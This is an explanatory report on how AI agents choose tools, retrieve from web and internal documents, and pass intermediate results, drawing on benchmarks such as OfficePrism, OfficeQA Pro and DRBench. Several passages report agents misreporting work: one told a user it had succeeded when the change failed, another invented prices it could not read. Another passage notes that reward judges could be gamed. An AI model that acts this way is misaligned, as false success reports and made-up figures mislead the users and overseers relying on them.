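A lead model can also hand parts of the task to subagents, each with its own tools and context window. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), from Microsoft Research, describes a system with a lead agent, the *Orchestrator*, and four specialists. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads files, Coder writes programs and ComputerTerminal runs them. The Orchestrator chooses among four agents instead of dozens of tools, and each specialist chooses from its own short list. This could reduce errors caused by similar tool names, as long as the Orchestrator picks the right specialist.

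The Orchestrator works in two loops. In the outer loop it writes a *task ledger* of known facts, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses, followed by a plan. In the inner loop it answers five questions before each step:

- Is the task complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

A counter goes up whenever the agents repeat themselves or make no progress. Once it passes two, the Orchestrator returns to the outer loop, analyzes what went wrong and writes a new plan. All the agents then clear their contexts and start again.

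The counter gives the team a way out of the loops that Kim, Moon and colleagues saw in ReAct. But clearing the contexts is risky if the task has lasting effects. Suppose the agents have emailed the Norvane memo and then get stuck on the spreadsheet. If the revised ledger doesn't record that the email was sent, the agents may send it again under the new plan.

In 2024 Magentic-One completed 38% of the tasks in GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 32.8% in WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. Fourney and colleagues found these results statistically comparable to those of the best systems at the time. Current models are much stronger, so the scores no longer indicate what such a team can do. The Orchestrator calls its specialists one after another, so delegation alone doesn't save time. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) builds on Magentic-One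 with a system called M1-Parallel.

*AgentX* (2025) adapts the Magentic-One design to MCP by giving each server its own agent. The Orchestrator plans using only a description of each agent and additional information about the servers. After using its tools, an agent passes on its reflections on the results instead of its full context. This keeps the other agents' inputs short, but they don't receive anything the reflections leave out. If the agent for the document store reports only Norvane's spending cap, the agent that writes the memo won't have the change-of-ownership clause, even if the web agent has just found information about the new owner.

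In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025) measured when a team of agents is worth this loss. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. On financial analysis that split well into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent, in relative terms. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

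Coordination overhead also hurt performance on tasks with many tools, such as business workflows with 16. Teams tended not to help when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. Errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked independently, but only 4.4-fold in teams where a central coordinator checked the results first.

These figures depend on giving a team and a single agent the same total number of tokens, which left each team member with fewer than a single agent would have. A commercial product can use more tokens. The statistical model behind the general rules explains only about 37% of the variation in results, although it predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

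A single Norvane review has little work to divide, because three of its seven calls depend on earlier ones and the look-ups are short. A review of 40 suppliers splits into 40 parts, and Microsoft's Auto setting can give parts of a job to subagents that work in parallel. One agent should probably make all the changes to the shared spreadsheet, so that subagents don't overwrite each other's rows.

### OfficePrism: choice and order in office tasks

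*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) tests tool choice and order on 420 office tasks in a simulated company with 75 employees and seven business functions, including finance, procurement and legal affairs. Each task stays within one function and offers the agent between 135 and 198 tools. In one example, the agent has to find the head of the design department, look up that person's main email account and switch on an out-of-office message.

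A task counts as solved only if the agent gives the right answer and leaves the database in the right state. The agent can use any sequence of calls that achieves this. The tasks fall into three levels by structure. The last column of the table gives the median across all configurations.

| Level | Structure | Tasks | Median calls in the reference solution | Median pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
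| L1 | One direct request | 105 | 1 | 83.8% |
| L2 | A later call uses an earlier result | 140 | 3 | 71.8% |
| L3 | At least two complications, such as a condition, a filter or a check after a change | 175 | 7 | 56.6% |

Liu and colleagues ran 124 configurations, each a combination of a model, a harness and a way of presenting the tools. Pass rates ranged from 22.6% to 76.4%, with a median of 67.9%, and all but two configurations reached at least 53.6%. L1 was the easiest level in every configuration, and L2 was easier than L3 in 122 of them. Pass rates fell less across the levels than they would if each call had an independent 84% chance of success, because seven such calls would all succeed only 29% of the time. Agents may recover from some errors, and some failures probably have little to do with the number of calls. The harder tasks also have longer requests and answers, so the order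 of the calls can't explain the whole gap.

The harness made a large difference. With the same model and presentation of the tools, the best and worst of five harnesses typically differed by 8.6 points. The top score, 76.4%, came from the model Kimi K3 with the full list of tools in a ReAct harness, which decides one step at a time, so that approach is evidently still competitive.

The benchmark also qualifies Anthropic's result for tool search. In 50 pairs matched by model and harness, searching for tools scored higher than using the full list in 30, tied in one and scored lower in 19. The median gain was only 1.1 points, with differences ranging from a loss of 9.6 to a gain of 11.2. Search scored higher in eight of ten pairs in the Claude Code harness but lower in eight of ten in ReAct. It took more steps in all 50 pairs, with a median of 4.7 extra.

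A gain of 1.1 points is within the normal variation between runs. When the team repeated some configurations, Kimi K3's average went from 74.4% to 73.1% and then 72.0%. The choice of tasks may also favour search slightly. The team added 120 of the 420 tasks after pilot tests, breaking ties in favour of search-friendly ones. But on the original 300 tasks, search won 30 pairs and lost 17.

The clearer advantage of tool search is that it saves tokens as the number of tools grows. Liu and colleagues tested 150 tasks while increasing the number of available tools from 158 to 898. With the full list, average use rose from 294,000 to 1,144,000 tokens per task and accuracy fell by 5.1 points. With search, average use rose only from 206,000 to 237,000 tokens and accuracy fell by 3.1 points. For a company with hundreds of tools, using fewer tokens is a better reason to choose search than the small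 and uneven gain in accuracy.

The remaining errors involve records and values more than the choice of tool. Liu and colleagues examined the 101 failures of Kimi K3 with tool search in a harness called DeepAgents. Among the failures that left the database wrong, the agent had changed the wrong record or entered the wrong value in 60%, and had never made the required change in 28%.

In another run, a user asked Claude Code to switch off her automatic email reply. The agent found the right account and tool, but passed the text `"False"` instead of the logical value `false`. The system treats any non-empty text as true, so the reply stayed on. The call returned no error, and the agent reported success.

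OfficePrism uses requests in Chinese and a single invented company, and most configurations ran only once. It also leaves out coordination between departments, which the Norvane review requires because its contract comes from procurement and its invoices from finance. Its scores are weak evidence of how often such wider tasks succeed.

### How models learn to order their calls

A model trained only to predict text has seen few complete sequences of tool calls. The most direct remedy is *imitation*, in which developers collect records of successful tasks, each with the request, the calls and the results, and train the model to predict the next call. This teaches the format of the calls and common sequences, such as looking up an address before sending an email.

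But *MATCH* (2026) notes that models trained this way cope poorly with new tools and unfamiliar arguments. One likely reason is that the records mostly show successful attempts. For example, a model that never saw a contract search return no results during training has had no practice in deciding what to do next.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task and gets a reward based on the outcome. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more probable. A company can't let an untrained agent practise on its real mailboxes, so developers build simulated workplaces. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes environments that each consist of a database and an MCP server with about 35 tools. The tool calls change the database, and a program checks its final state. *Rufus-Air* takes these environments from *Agent World Model* (2026), which uses 1,024 separate copies at each step of its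 own training.

A common method is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each reward with the group's average. In simplified form, the *advantage* of attempt *i* in a group of *n* is

*Aᵢ* = *rᵢ* − (*r*₁ + … + *rₙ*)/*n*,

where *r* is the reward. Training raises the probability of the calls in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. For this reason, the developers of Rufus-Air removed the tasks that their model always or never solved, which left about 2,000.

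Long tasks make this problem worse. Suppose a model gets each of seven calls right half the time, independently of the others, and earns a reward only if all seven are right. It then succeeds in 0.8% of attempts, and 88% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore give partial credit in *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis*. One part of their reward measures whether individual calls are correct, and the other measures whether each call comes after the calls it depends on. An attempt at the Norvane review that gets six calls right but reads the wrong year's spending would still earn some reward. However, a model may learn to collect partial credit for plausible calls without finishing the task.

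CoreCraft, the simulated support department, holds more than 2,500 records, such as customers, orders and warranty policies, and offers 23 tools through MCP. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 CoreCraft tasks. The model attempted each task 16 times. A second language model checked each final response against a list of criteria written by experts, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

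After one pass through the training tasks, the model met every criterion on 36.76% of 150 new CoreCraft tasks, up from 25.37%. It also improved outside the simulation, from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks across 32 applications. The share of Toolathlon tasks it solved in all three attempts (pass^3) rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. Those tasks have little in common with customer support, so the model seems to have learned skills that apply beyond the simulated shop.

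Part of the improvement was in the order of steps. When a customer's PC parts didn't fit together, the original model checked only some of them and recommended changes in the wrong order. The trained model retrieved the customer's order and the catalogue, found that the case and motherboard were incompatible, recommended a new case and then calculated the total. It also averaged more turns per task on Toolathlon, 33.2 instead of 27.9.

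The reward didn't score the order of the calls directly, so good ordering increased the reward only by leading to better answers. This design has a weakness in office work, because a judge that sees only the final response could reward the model for reporting a spreadsheet update it never made. The checking program in *Rufus-Air* would catch this because it inspects the database itself.

Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, the company that built CoreCraft, and they credit the gains to its realism. They trained only one model and didn't compare CoreCraft with a simpler or less realistic simulation. The results support training in a simulated workplace, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from the realism.

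## How does a model combine web pages with internal documents?

Some questions in the Norvane review need both the web and the company's own files. Suppose the manager asks, "How much more will Norvane charge us next year?" Under the contract, prices rise each January in line with an index named in Annex B, but the index's latest value is only on the web. The agent has to find the clause, read the annex to identify the index, and then look up its value. Its success depends largely on whether it can search again after reading the first results.

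### One-shot and iterative retrieval

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search program fetches passages and the harness adds them to the model's input. The simplest version is *one-shot retrieval*. The program fetches a fixed number of passages, often ten, that best match the question, and the model answers from those. In *iterative retrieval*, the model calls the search tool itself, reads what comes back, changes its query and searches again. Here is how two rounds of each might go:

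| | One-shot retrieval | Iterative retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | The harness searches with the manager's question and fetches ten passages, including the price clause. The model answers that prices will follow the index in Annex B, which it can't identify. | The model runs the same search and reads the same clause. It then opens the contract at Annex B and finds the index: producer prices for paper and board. |
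| Round 2 | The manager asks which index Annex B names. The harness starts a new search. Many contracts have an Annex B, and the best match comes from Norvane Logistics. | The model searches the web for the index and finds a rise of 3.1%. Applied to last year's spending of €262,480, that adds about €8,100. |

With iterative retrieval, the model works out what is missing and searches for it, which the manager would have to do with one-shot retrieval. The second query uses a term that the model could only have learned from the first document. The web query should contain only the name of the index, because the search provider would also see any contract terms included there.

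Mistral's *Agentic Search. More accurate and efficient results from your AI systems* (2026) compares one-shot and iterative retrieval on a real question about total US defence spending in 1953, added up from the monthly figures. One-shot retrieval returned ten passages from Treasury bulletins that each covered part of the year, and the model had figures only for January to June. With iterative retrieval, a second search for the last months of 1953 found the February 1954 bulletin, which listed figures for all twelve months. The model read that page and added them up to get $44,463 million.

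Mistral sells the search tools in this comparison, but it also recommends one-shot retrieval for short, clean documents and for questions whose answer has a predictable location, such as a request for the finance director's address.

A second search helps only if the new query is different enough from the first. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, a study of agents and people searching document collections, found that weaker models kept making small changes to a failed query, while the best agents and the best human researchers tried completely different terms. Even the best agents succeeded on the first try only 12% of the time and made up for it with up to nine rounds of searching. One model with unconstrained search used 270 million tokens, costing about $850 per benchmark run, and did no better than a simpler agent built on the same model.

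### What tools add to a set of passages

*Agentic Context Strategies for Multi-Format Document Understanding* (Uniyal, Singh and Nadel, 2026) compares four ways to give a model a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file it must answer questions about: the whole document (up to 32,000 tokens), ten retrieved passages, the whole document with tools, or an outline with tools. The Microsoft team also tested the ten passages with tools. The tools let the model search the document, list its sections, read a full section or fetch more passages, with a limit of 15 calls. The team ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on 50 questions per format, and most of the Word and Excel questions were about company finances. The table gives the best model's score in each case.

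| What the model received | Word | Excel | PowerPoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passages | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Whole document | 22% | 18% | 24% |
| Whole document with tools | 40% | 36% | 32% |
| Outline with tools | 42% | 40% | 36% |
| Ten passages with tools | 46% | 43% | 38% |

The jump from 6% to 46% compares GPT-5 without tools to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tools. Adding tools raised GPT-5's score only from 6% to 16%, and Sonnet 4.5's from 2% to 46%. The test had 50 questions, so 46% is 23 correct answers and 6% is three.

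The lower figure, 6%, may also be wrong, because a chart in the same paper shows 24.3% for retrieval alone on the Word questions. It is also surprisingly low given that the average Word document had about 15,000 tokens, so ten passages of 1,000 tokens should have covered roughly half of it. Tools probably help a good deal, but the eightfold gain is too uncertain to rely on.

Tools may have helped simply by giving the model more text, so Uniyal and colleagues tested repeated retrieval without tools. Five rounds reached 24% on the Word questions, while tools that picked sections at random reached only 14%. The model did best when it could use what it had read to choose what to read next. In one failure without tools, the model had to work out how operating expenses had changed from the previous year, but the passages contained the figure for 2019 and not for 2018. Reasoning could not supply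 the missing figure, but a model with tools could search for it.

With tools, the mix of errors changed. In a sample of 100, missing information fell from 62% to 18% of errors, but calculation errors rose from 12% to 34% and invented content from 4% to 10%. There were fewer errors in total with tools, so the number of errors of these last two kinds rose less than their shares did. If the sample reflects the Word results, invented content rose from about four to about five in every 100 answers.

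Searching also takes time. Sonnet 4.5 took 48 seconds per question with passages and tools, compared with 6 seconds with passages alone. Accuracy was highest on questions that took seven to ten calls and fell to 10% on those that took more than 15 calls, probably partly because harder questions take more calls. Some extra calls were also unnecessary. When asked how many employees a company had, one model found the answer in its first search result, then read nine sections and ran out of calls before answering.

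### Search, parsing and reasoning

An agent can fail by not finding the right page, misreading it, or drawing the wrong conclusion from it. *Parsing*, which turns a page into text and tables that a model can use, is easy for a web page but hard for a scanned table with nested headings and footnotes.

*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from the data company Databricks, separates these causes better than most benchmarks. Its 133 questions concern 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins published over nearly a century. One question requires fitting a regression line to income tax receipts from 1929 to 1942. For 22% of them, the model also needs a value from the web, such as an exchange rate. Unless stated otherwise, the score counts only exact answers, so 543.1 million is wrong if the correct answer is 543 million.

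Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each in its maker's own harness, averaged 34.1% with access to all the documents. Without the documents, models answered fewer than 5% of questions from memory and fewer than 12% with web search. Databricks then gave the agents the right pages, the output of its own parsing software, or both. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were:

| What the agent received | Correct answers out of 133 |
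|---|---|
| All documents, as PDFs | 64 |
| All documents, parsed | 72 |
| The right pages, as PDFs | 81 |
| The right pages, parsed | 89 |

Giving Opus the right pages added 17 correct answers, and parsing added eight. Opus still got the other 44 questions wrong with both kinds of help. In a related test, models given the right pages applied the wrong financial formula, mixed up units and misread charts. Parsing mattered more for GPT-5.4, raising its score on the full collection from 48 to 75. Databricks sells the parsing software, so it had an interest in this result, but other tests also point to parsing problems. GPT-5.4 did about 15% worse on documents from the 1930s to the 1970s than on later ones, which are easier to read.

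Scores have since improved. OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reports 50% for GPT-5.5. In August, Mistral reported 51.9% for the open model GLM-5.2 with its search tools, compared with 6.3% for one-shot retrieval. Bozhinov's *SOTA results on Databricks OfficeQA* reports 57.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 58.65% for a system from his own company, Parsewise, a lead of one question. Bozhinov also disputes 15 of the 133 official answers and says Parsewise would score 69.9% if its answers to those questions were counted as correct. Small differences between the top scores mean little until someone independent checks the disputed answers.

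Databricks has also released a harder version with 90 questions about federal accounts from 1793 to 2024. Each question draws on an average of 6.7 documents, compared with about two in the original. According to Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*, four models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 37.5% in their makers' harnesses and 52.8% in Databricks' product, which parses the documents first. The remaining errors came from parsing, from figures that later reports had revised, and from confusion about which agency or category a figure covered.

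### Choosing between the web and other sources

In OfficeQA Pro, most of the evidence is in one document collection, but *InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could combine several sources. Its 621 questions cover medicine, finance, maps, video and the web, and the agents could use 77 MCP tools. One question required agents to identify a clinical trial from the bacterium the trial tested and the location of a study site north of a particular Chicago highway.

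GPT-5 answered 38.2% of questions correctly with web search alone and 38.6% with the specialised tools. By subject, accuracy rose by 10 points for video and 7.4 for maps but fell by 9 for finance and 9.7 for medicine. The specialised tools replaced web search in these single-subject tests, so its absence may partly explain the losses. On the 103 questions that spanned several subjects, GPT-5 answered 41 correctly with every tool available and 43 with web search alone.

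When GPT-5 had only web search, most of its errors came from searching for and selecting evidence. Du and colleagues attributed 39.6% of the errors to missing the needed information and 28.2% to generalising too far from partial evidence, but only 5.9% to gaps in reasoning. They had no error category for parsing, and the study's tools cover subjects such as maps and company finances, not a firm's own files.

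*DRBench* (2025), led by ServiceNow Research, comes closer to the Norvane review. Each of its 100 tasks asks for a report that combines a fact from the public web with facts hidden in an invented company's emails, chats, spreadsheets and other files. The main score, *insight recall*, is the share of these facts that appear in the report. The best system, OpenAI's Deep Research with GPT-5, scored about 42% when it received the files directly. The benchmark's own agent, also with GPT-5, scored 38.9% when given the files and 36.5% when it had to find them through the company's applications. For this model, picking out the facts that mattered was therefore a larger problem than using the applications.

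Agents did worst on the web part. One task asks how a grocery chain could use FSMA 204, a US food-tracing rule, to improve safety and customer trust. The company's files don't explain the rule, so the agent needs to look it up by name. The agents searched for general phrases such as "food safety best practices", and none retrieved the relevant text. The researchers attribute this to the choice of query and a failure to notice that the files lacked essential information. In the Norvane case, an agent would make the same mistake if it searched for "paper price trends" even though it had read the name of the index in Annex B. These results are for 2025 models, and newer ones may be better at noticing what the files lack.

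### When sources disagree

Even an agent that finds everything may find three different answers. Suppose that in November 2026 the search for Norvane's next price rise returns these:

| Source | January price rise | Date | Status | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norvane's website | 6% | October 2026 | Public announcement | Customers on list prices |
| Renewal agreement in the document store | 4% | September 2026 | Unsigned draft | A future contract |
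| Contract in the document store | The index, up 3.1% | March 2024 | Signed and in force | The manager's company |

The oldest source has the correct answer, so an agent that simply picks the most recent one will report 6% and overstate the increase by about €7,600. Ranking internal files above the web would rule out the website, but the agent would still have to choose between the draft and the contract.

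When sources seem to conflict, it makes sense for the model to check first whether they cover the same thing, because often they don't. For example, a company's website may list the price for customers without a contract, which doesn't contradict the price in a particular customer's contract. In one OfficeQA Pro question about the federal debt, models used figures they remembered from a different government office, which defined debt differently. The result was only about 0.5% off, so the error was easy to miss.

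The next check is *status*, because a draft only records a proposal and isn't binding until someone signs or approves it. A source's *authority* depends on the claim. The signed contract is the best source for Norvane's prices, but the public company register is a better source for Norvane's current owner than a supplier record from 2024. Anyone can publish a web page, including someone who wants to mislead the agent, so the agent should give little weight to what a page says about its own reliability.

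A document's date matters most when the model must choose between versions of the same information. A question in the second OfficeQA Pro benchmark asks for the trend in Medicare spending from 1990 to 1994. The agent must use the latest revision of each year's figure, which appears in a later report, instead of the figure first published. The first published figure would be the right one if the question were about what officials knew in 1990.

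The model can make these checks only if it sees the relevant details. An index that splits a document into passages may separate the price clause from a cover page marked "Draft". If the search returns the passage without its date and status, the model has to open the file and look for a signature. If the conflict remains, the model should give both figures with their sources in the memo and let the manager decide.

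None of these benchmarks directly tests this choice by giving an agent a web page and an internal file that disagree, so a company can't use them to learn how often an agent would choose the contract over the website. DRBench's annotators even checked samples of the files to make sure they didn't contradict each other.

### When the agent can't read the source

At an event in Paris in March 2026, Microsoft compared its Copilot with the ChatGPT and Claude add-ins for Office. In the demonstration, described in LeMagIT's *Copilot Cowork, agents IA*, a fictional sportswear company needed slides for a product launch. The planned prices were in an encrypted email. Copilot could read it and put the prices on the slides. ChatGPT could connect to Outlook but couldn't open the encrypted email or the transcripts of Teams meetings, and it made up prices and other financial forecasts.

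Microsoft staged this comparison itself, and it controls who can read encrypted mail in its system. According to LeMagIT, that restriction held Claude back. The demonstration is good evidence that an agent without access can invent figures, but it doesn't show how often this happens or that Copilot would behave better without access.

The request is for slides with prices, and the model has learned from many such slides that a number belongs there. It may therefore invent a plausible price unless something in its input makes leaving the price out more likely. The harness can help by returning a clear error, such as "Email found, but encrypted". An empty result is more ambiguous, because it could mean that no such email exists, the search used the wrong words, or the manager lacks permission. A permission-aware search is often designed to return nothing when the user lacks access, since even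 a file's title can be confidential.

The agent should then leave the price blank, say which source it couldn't open and ask the manager for the figure. Access to other tools may make it less likely to leave a gap. In the study by Uniyal and colleagues, models declined to answer 24% of the Word questions without tools and 14% with them. Many of the extra answers were right, but a model that has already searched ten files may also be more likely to guess at whatever is still missing.

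### Citations in the finished memo

The finance director can't tell a retrieved figure from an invented one unless the memo gives its source. A useful citation identifies the document, the page or cell, and the date, since a link to a 60-page contract leaves her to search for the clause. For a calculated figure, such as the extra €8,100, the memo should cite the spending record and the index, and show the calculation. She also needs permission to open the internal documents, and she may not have it even if the manager does.

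A citation can point to a real document that doesn't support the claim. *DRBench* tests for this by retrieving the five passages in the cited document that best match each claim, then using a language model to judge whether they support it. A claim with no citation, or with a source that doesn't exist, fails automatically. For OpenAI's Deep Research, 83.6% of claims passed, compared with 72.1% for the benchmark's own agent when it worked through the company's applications. When that agent wrote a more detailed research plan first, it found slightly more of the required facts, but only 62.3% of its claims passed.

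Such a check can't catch a claim that accurately cites the wrong source. If the memo says Norvane's prices will rise by 4% and cites the draft renewal, the claim passes the check because the draft supports it. The director would need to see the word "draft" next to the citation to know the figure isn't binding.

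## What happens to intermediate results between one tool and the next?

An *intermediate artefact* is anything a task produces along the way and uses later, such as a search result, a table, a file or a draft. In the Norvane review, the agent reads invoices in the finance system, and their total ends up in the spreadsheet and the memo. By default, the model passes such data between tools by reading it and writing it out again. Alternatively, the data can stay in a program, in a file or on a server, and the model sees only part of it or a reference to it.

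### Copying through the context

Most agent frameworks pass data as text at every interface, according to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), so the model has to write out a result again whenever the next tool needs it.

In a post on code execution with MCP, Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a sales record in Salesforce. Copying the transcript doesn't require the model to interpret it, but the whole text passes through the model twice, first as the result of the Drive call and then as an argument of the Salesforce call. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens. A longer document might not fit in the context window.

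The model can also make mistakes as it copies. Suppose the transcript has 25,000 tokens and the model gets one token in 100,000 wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^25,000, or about 22%. A wrong word in a transcript may do no harm, but if the model copies Norvane's spending cap as €204,000 instead of €240,000, the spreadsheet accepts the figure and the overspend in the memo is €58,480 instead of €22,480.

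*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) describes a similar error, in which a model correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. The benchmark has 15 tasks in simulated services such as email, Google Sheets and an online shop. It keeps the tasks the same but increases the data the agent has to look through from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with 75 test cases at each of seven sizes. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 96.0% to 14.7%, GPT-5.2's from 72.0% to 21.3% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 64.0% to 17.3%.

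Opus's decline is partly explained by its context window of 200,000 tokens, because the harness cut off the oldest text when the window was full. Such cuts can't explain much of Gemini's decline, because its window holds over a million tokens. Agents also stopped searching too soon. One read the first 100 products of a shop that sold more than 200, found no match and stopped. These models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

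Agents don't need much of the text that fills their context, but it is hard to predict which parts they will need. In the benchmark runs covered in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents later used only 27% of the tokens in tool results, and they used nothing from 36% of the results.

### Keeping results in a program

In *programmatic tool calling*, the model writes a program that calls the tools and receives only the program's output. Anthropic gives the example of finding which members of a 20-person team exceeded their third-quarter travel budget, when each person has 50 to 100 expense lines. With ordinary tool calls, more than 2,000 lines enter the context, and the model has to add up each person's spending itself.

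Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the current documentation, describes five steps:

1. The model writes a Python program in which each tool is a function.
2. The program starts in a *container*, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers.
3. When the program calls a tool, it pauses and the harness receives the request.
4. The harness runs the tool and returns the result to the program, without adding it to the model's context.
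5. When the program ends, the model reads the output and continues the task.

A simple program for the travel budgets could look like this:

```python
over_budget = []
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    lines = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    spent = sum(line["amount"] for line in lines)
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    if spent > limit:
        over_budget.append([person["name"], spent, limit])
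print(over_budget)
```

The model receives only the last line's output, which lists the two or three people who spent too much. Anthropic says this reduces 200 KB of expense data to 1 KB, although the same post elsewhere gives the size of the raw data as just over 50 KB. At four characters per token, 200 KB is about 50,000 tokens. Python also does the sums more reliably than a model would on its own.

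Anthropic found that keeping intermediate results out of the model's context cut average use on complex research tasks from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens, or 37%. The company's post on MCP gives a much larger reduction, from 150,000 to 2,000 tokens, but that figure is an illustration, and the saving comes from loading only the tool definitions the task needs, not from keeping results out of the context.

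Accuracy improved slightly in the 2025 tests, for example from 46.5% to 51.2% on GAIA. In later internal tests, Anthropic found that programmatic calling reduced billed input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations with one or two calls per turn, scores also stayed the same, but the cost rose by about 8%. On short tasks, the extra work of writing a program and starting a container outweighs the savings.

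The same idea works with MCP if a developer makes each server's tools available as code. A program can then fetch the transcript from Drive and pass it to Salesforce without the model reading it. Anthropic also suggests that the harness can hide personal data by showing the model a placeholder for each email address and restoring the real one when another tool needs it. The developer has to provide a secure place to run the code and limit what it can use. Anthropic's hosted version can't call tools that come through its own MCP connector, so developers have to connect those servers another way.

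### Code compared with ordinary tool calls

Patel, Sen and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC compared the two methods in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (August 2026). They tested 14 Anthropic and OpenAI models released between November 2024 and July 2026. The main test used 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments.

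With code, 11 of the 14 models matched or exceeded their scores with ordinary calls. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% to 82.8% and GPT-5.6 Terra from 73.5% to 84.1%. But the averages across all 14 models are less favourable to code:

| Test | Tasks | Ordinary calls | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 309 | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Chains of 2 to 20 calls | 52 | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| 7 to 48 independent calls | 32 | 96.0% | 98.2% |
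| Context flooded with 128 tool definitions | 31 | 81.3% | 78.1% |

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini pulled down the average in the main test. They often wrote the characters `\n` where the program needed a line break, so any program longer than one line crashed. The other 11 models averaged 82.3% with code and 78.0% with ordinary calls. Patel and colleagues see the line-break error as a difference between older and newer models. That doesn't quite fit, because GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had the problem and GPT-5-nano, from August 2025, didn't.

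In the chain test, each call needed the result of the one before. The study reports that models scored 18.8 points higher with code on chains of 12 or more calls. This figure appears only in the introduction, without scores for individual models, and just ten of the 52 chains had 13 calls or more. Across all lengths, six models did better with code, seven did worse and one did equally well. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.2% with code and 80.8% without it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.1% with code and 88.5% without it.

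A more basic limitation of the chain test is that its tools only returned the arguments they received. One task asked for the circumference of a circle and then for the perimeter of a square with sides of that length. The circle tool returned only the radius, so the model's program calculated the circumference itself. A model can't work out Norvane's invoice total that way. The study is good evidence that recent models can write tool calls as code, but it hardly tests whether code carries real results from one tool to the next more reliably.

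In the flooding test, each model received 128 tool definitions, most of them irrelevant. Compared with a test that included only the necessary definitions, accuracy fell by 2.3 points with ordinary calls and rose by 5.5 points with code. The three models with the line-break problem account for about 90% of that rise, and ordinary calls were still more accurate on average. Accuracy fell by 32 points with a third method, in which the model looked up the definitions in files. This method resembles the design in Anthropic's example, where token use dropped from 150,000 to 2,000, which suggests that such savings could reduce accuracy. The test flooded the context only with definitions, so it doesn't measure how well ordinary calls or code handle a large result such as a long invoice list.

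Code had its clearest advantage when a task needed many independent calls. With ordinary calls, Claude Sonnet 5 made every call in tasks that needed up to 70, but it failed all the tasks that needed 100. With code, it completed the 100-call tasks too. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 calls with either method. Code also used fewer tokens once a task needed more than about 26 calls. Reading the spending of 40 suppliers takes more calls than that, though a single Norvane review takes far fewer.

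### When the model needs to see the data

A program handles only the cases the model planned for when writing it. The travel-budget program adds up every expense line, so if the system records a refund as a positive amount, the employee's total comes out too high. The model receives only a name, a total and a limit, none of which suggests a mistake. If it had read the expense lines, it might have noticed the word "refund".

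The Norvane invoices could cause the same problem. One of the 41 might carry the comment "disputed, do not pay", or belong to Norvane Logistics. A program that reads only the amounts would include it in either case. A program is even less suitable for the contract, because a search for "change of ownership" would miss a clause headed "change of control".

Anthropic advises against programmatic calling when the model should see and reason about all the intermediate results, when each call depends on the model's reading of the last result, or when there are only a few short results. Reviewing one supplier meets most of these conditions. For 40 suppliers, a program could fetch the invoices and print each supplier's total, the number of invoices, any comments, and any negative or unusually large amounts. The model would then read a few rows per supplier and could ask for more.

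Calls with lasting effects are also safer outside the program. Anthropic's container waits about four minutes for a tool's reply, then reports a timeout to the program, and the model typically tries the call again. If the call sends an email, the retry could send a duplicate, just as it could after a lost MCP connection. If the model sends the email in a separate call, the harness can also request the manager's approval first.

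### Files, notes and handles

Data that the agent needs after a program ends has to be stored. The table lists four common places to store it, the drawbacks of each, and how an interrupted task can resume from there.

| Where the data goes | What the model may lose | What can go stale | How the task resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file in the workspace | Anything it doesn't read again | The copy, if the source changes | The agent reopens the file |
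| The agent's own notes | Details and reasons it left out | Conclusions based on old data | The agent reads its notes and checks them |
| A server, under a handle | The content, unless a tool shows it | The handle, if the server deletes the data | The agent passes the handle again |
| A compaction summary | Anything the summary omits | Plans and unconfirmed findings | The agent continues from the summary |

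A harness can automatically save long results to files. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) describes a system that saves the complete output of each command to a file. If the output is too long, the model sees only the beginning and end, with the full size and the file's location. For a list of 300 invoices, it would see the first few and the last few, and could search the file for the rest. This avoids losing the data that truncation would discard, provided the model doesn't mistake the excerpt for the whole list.

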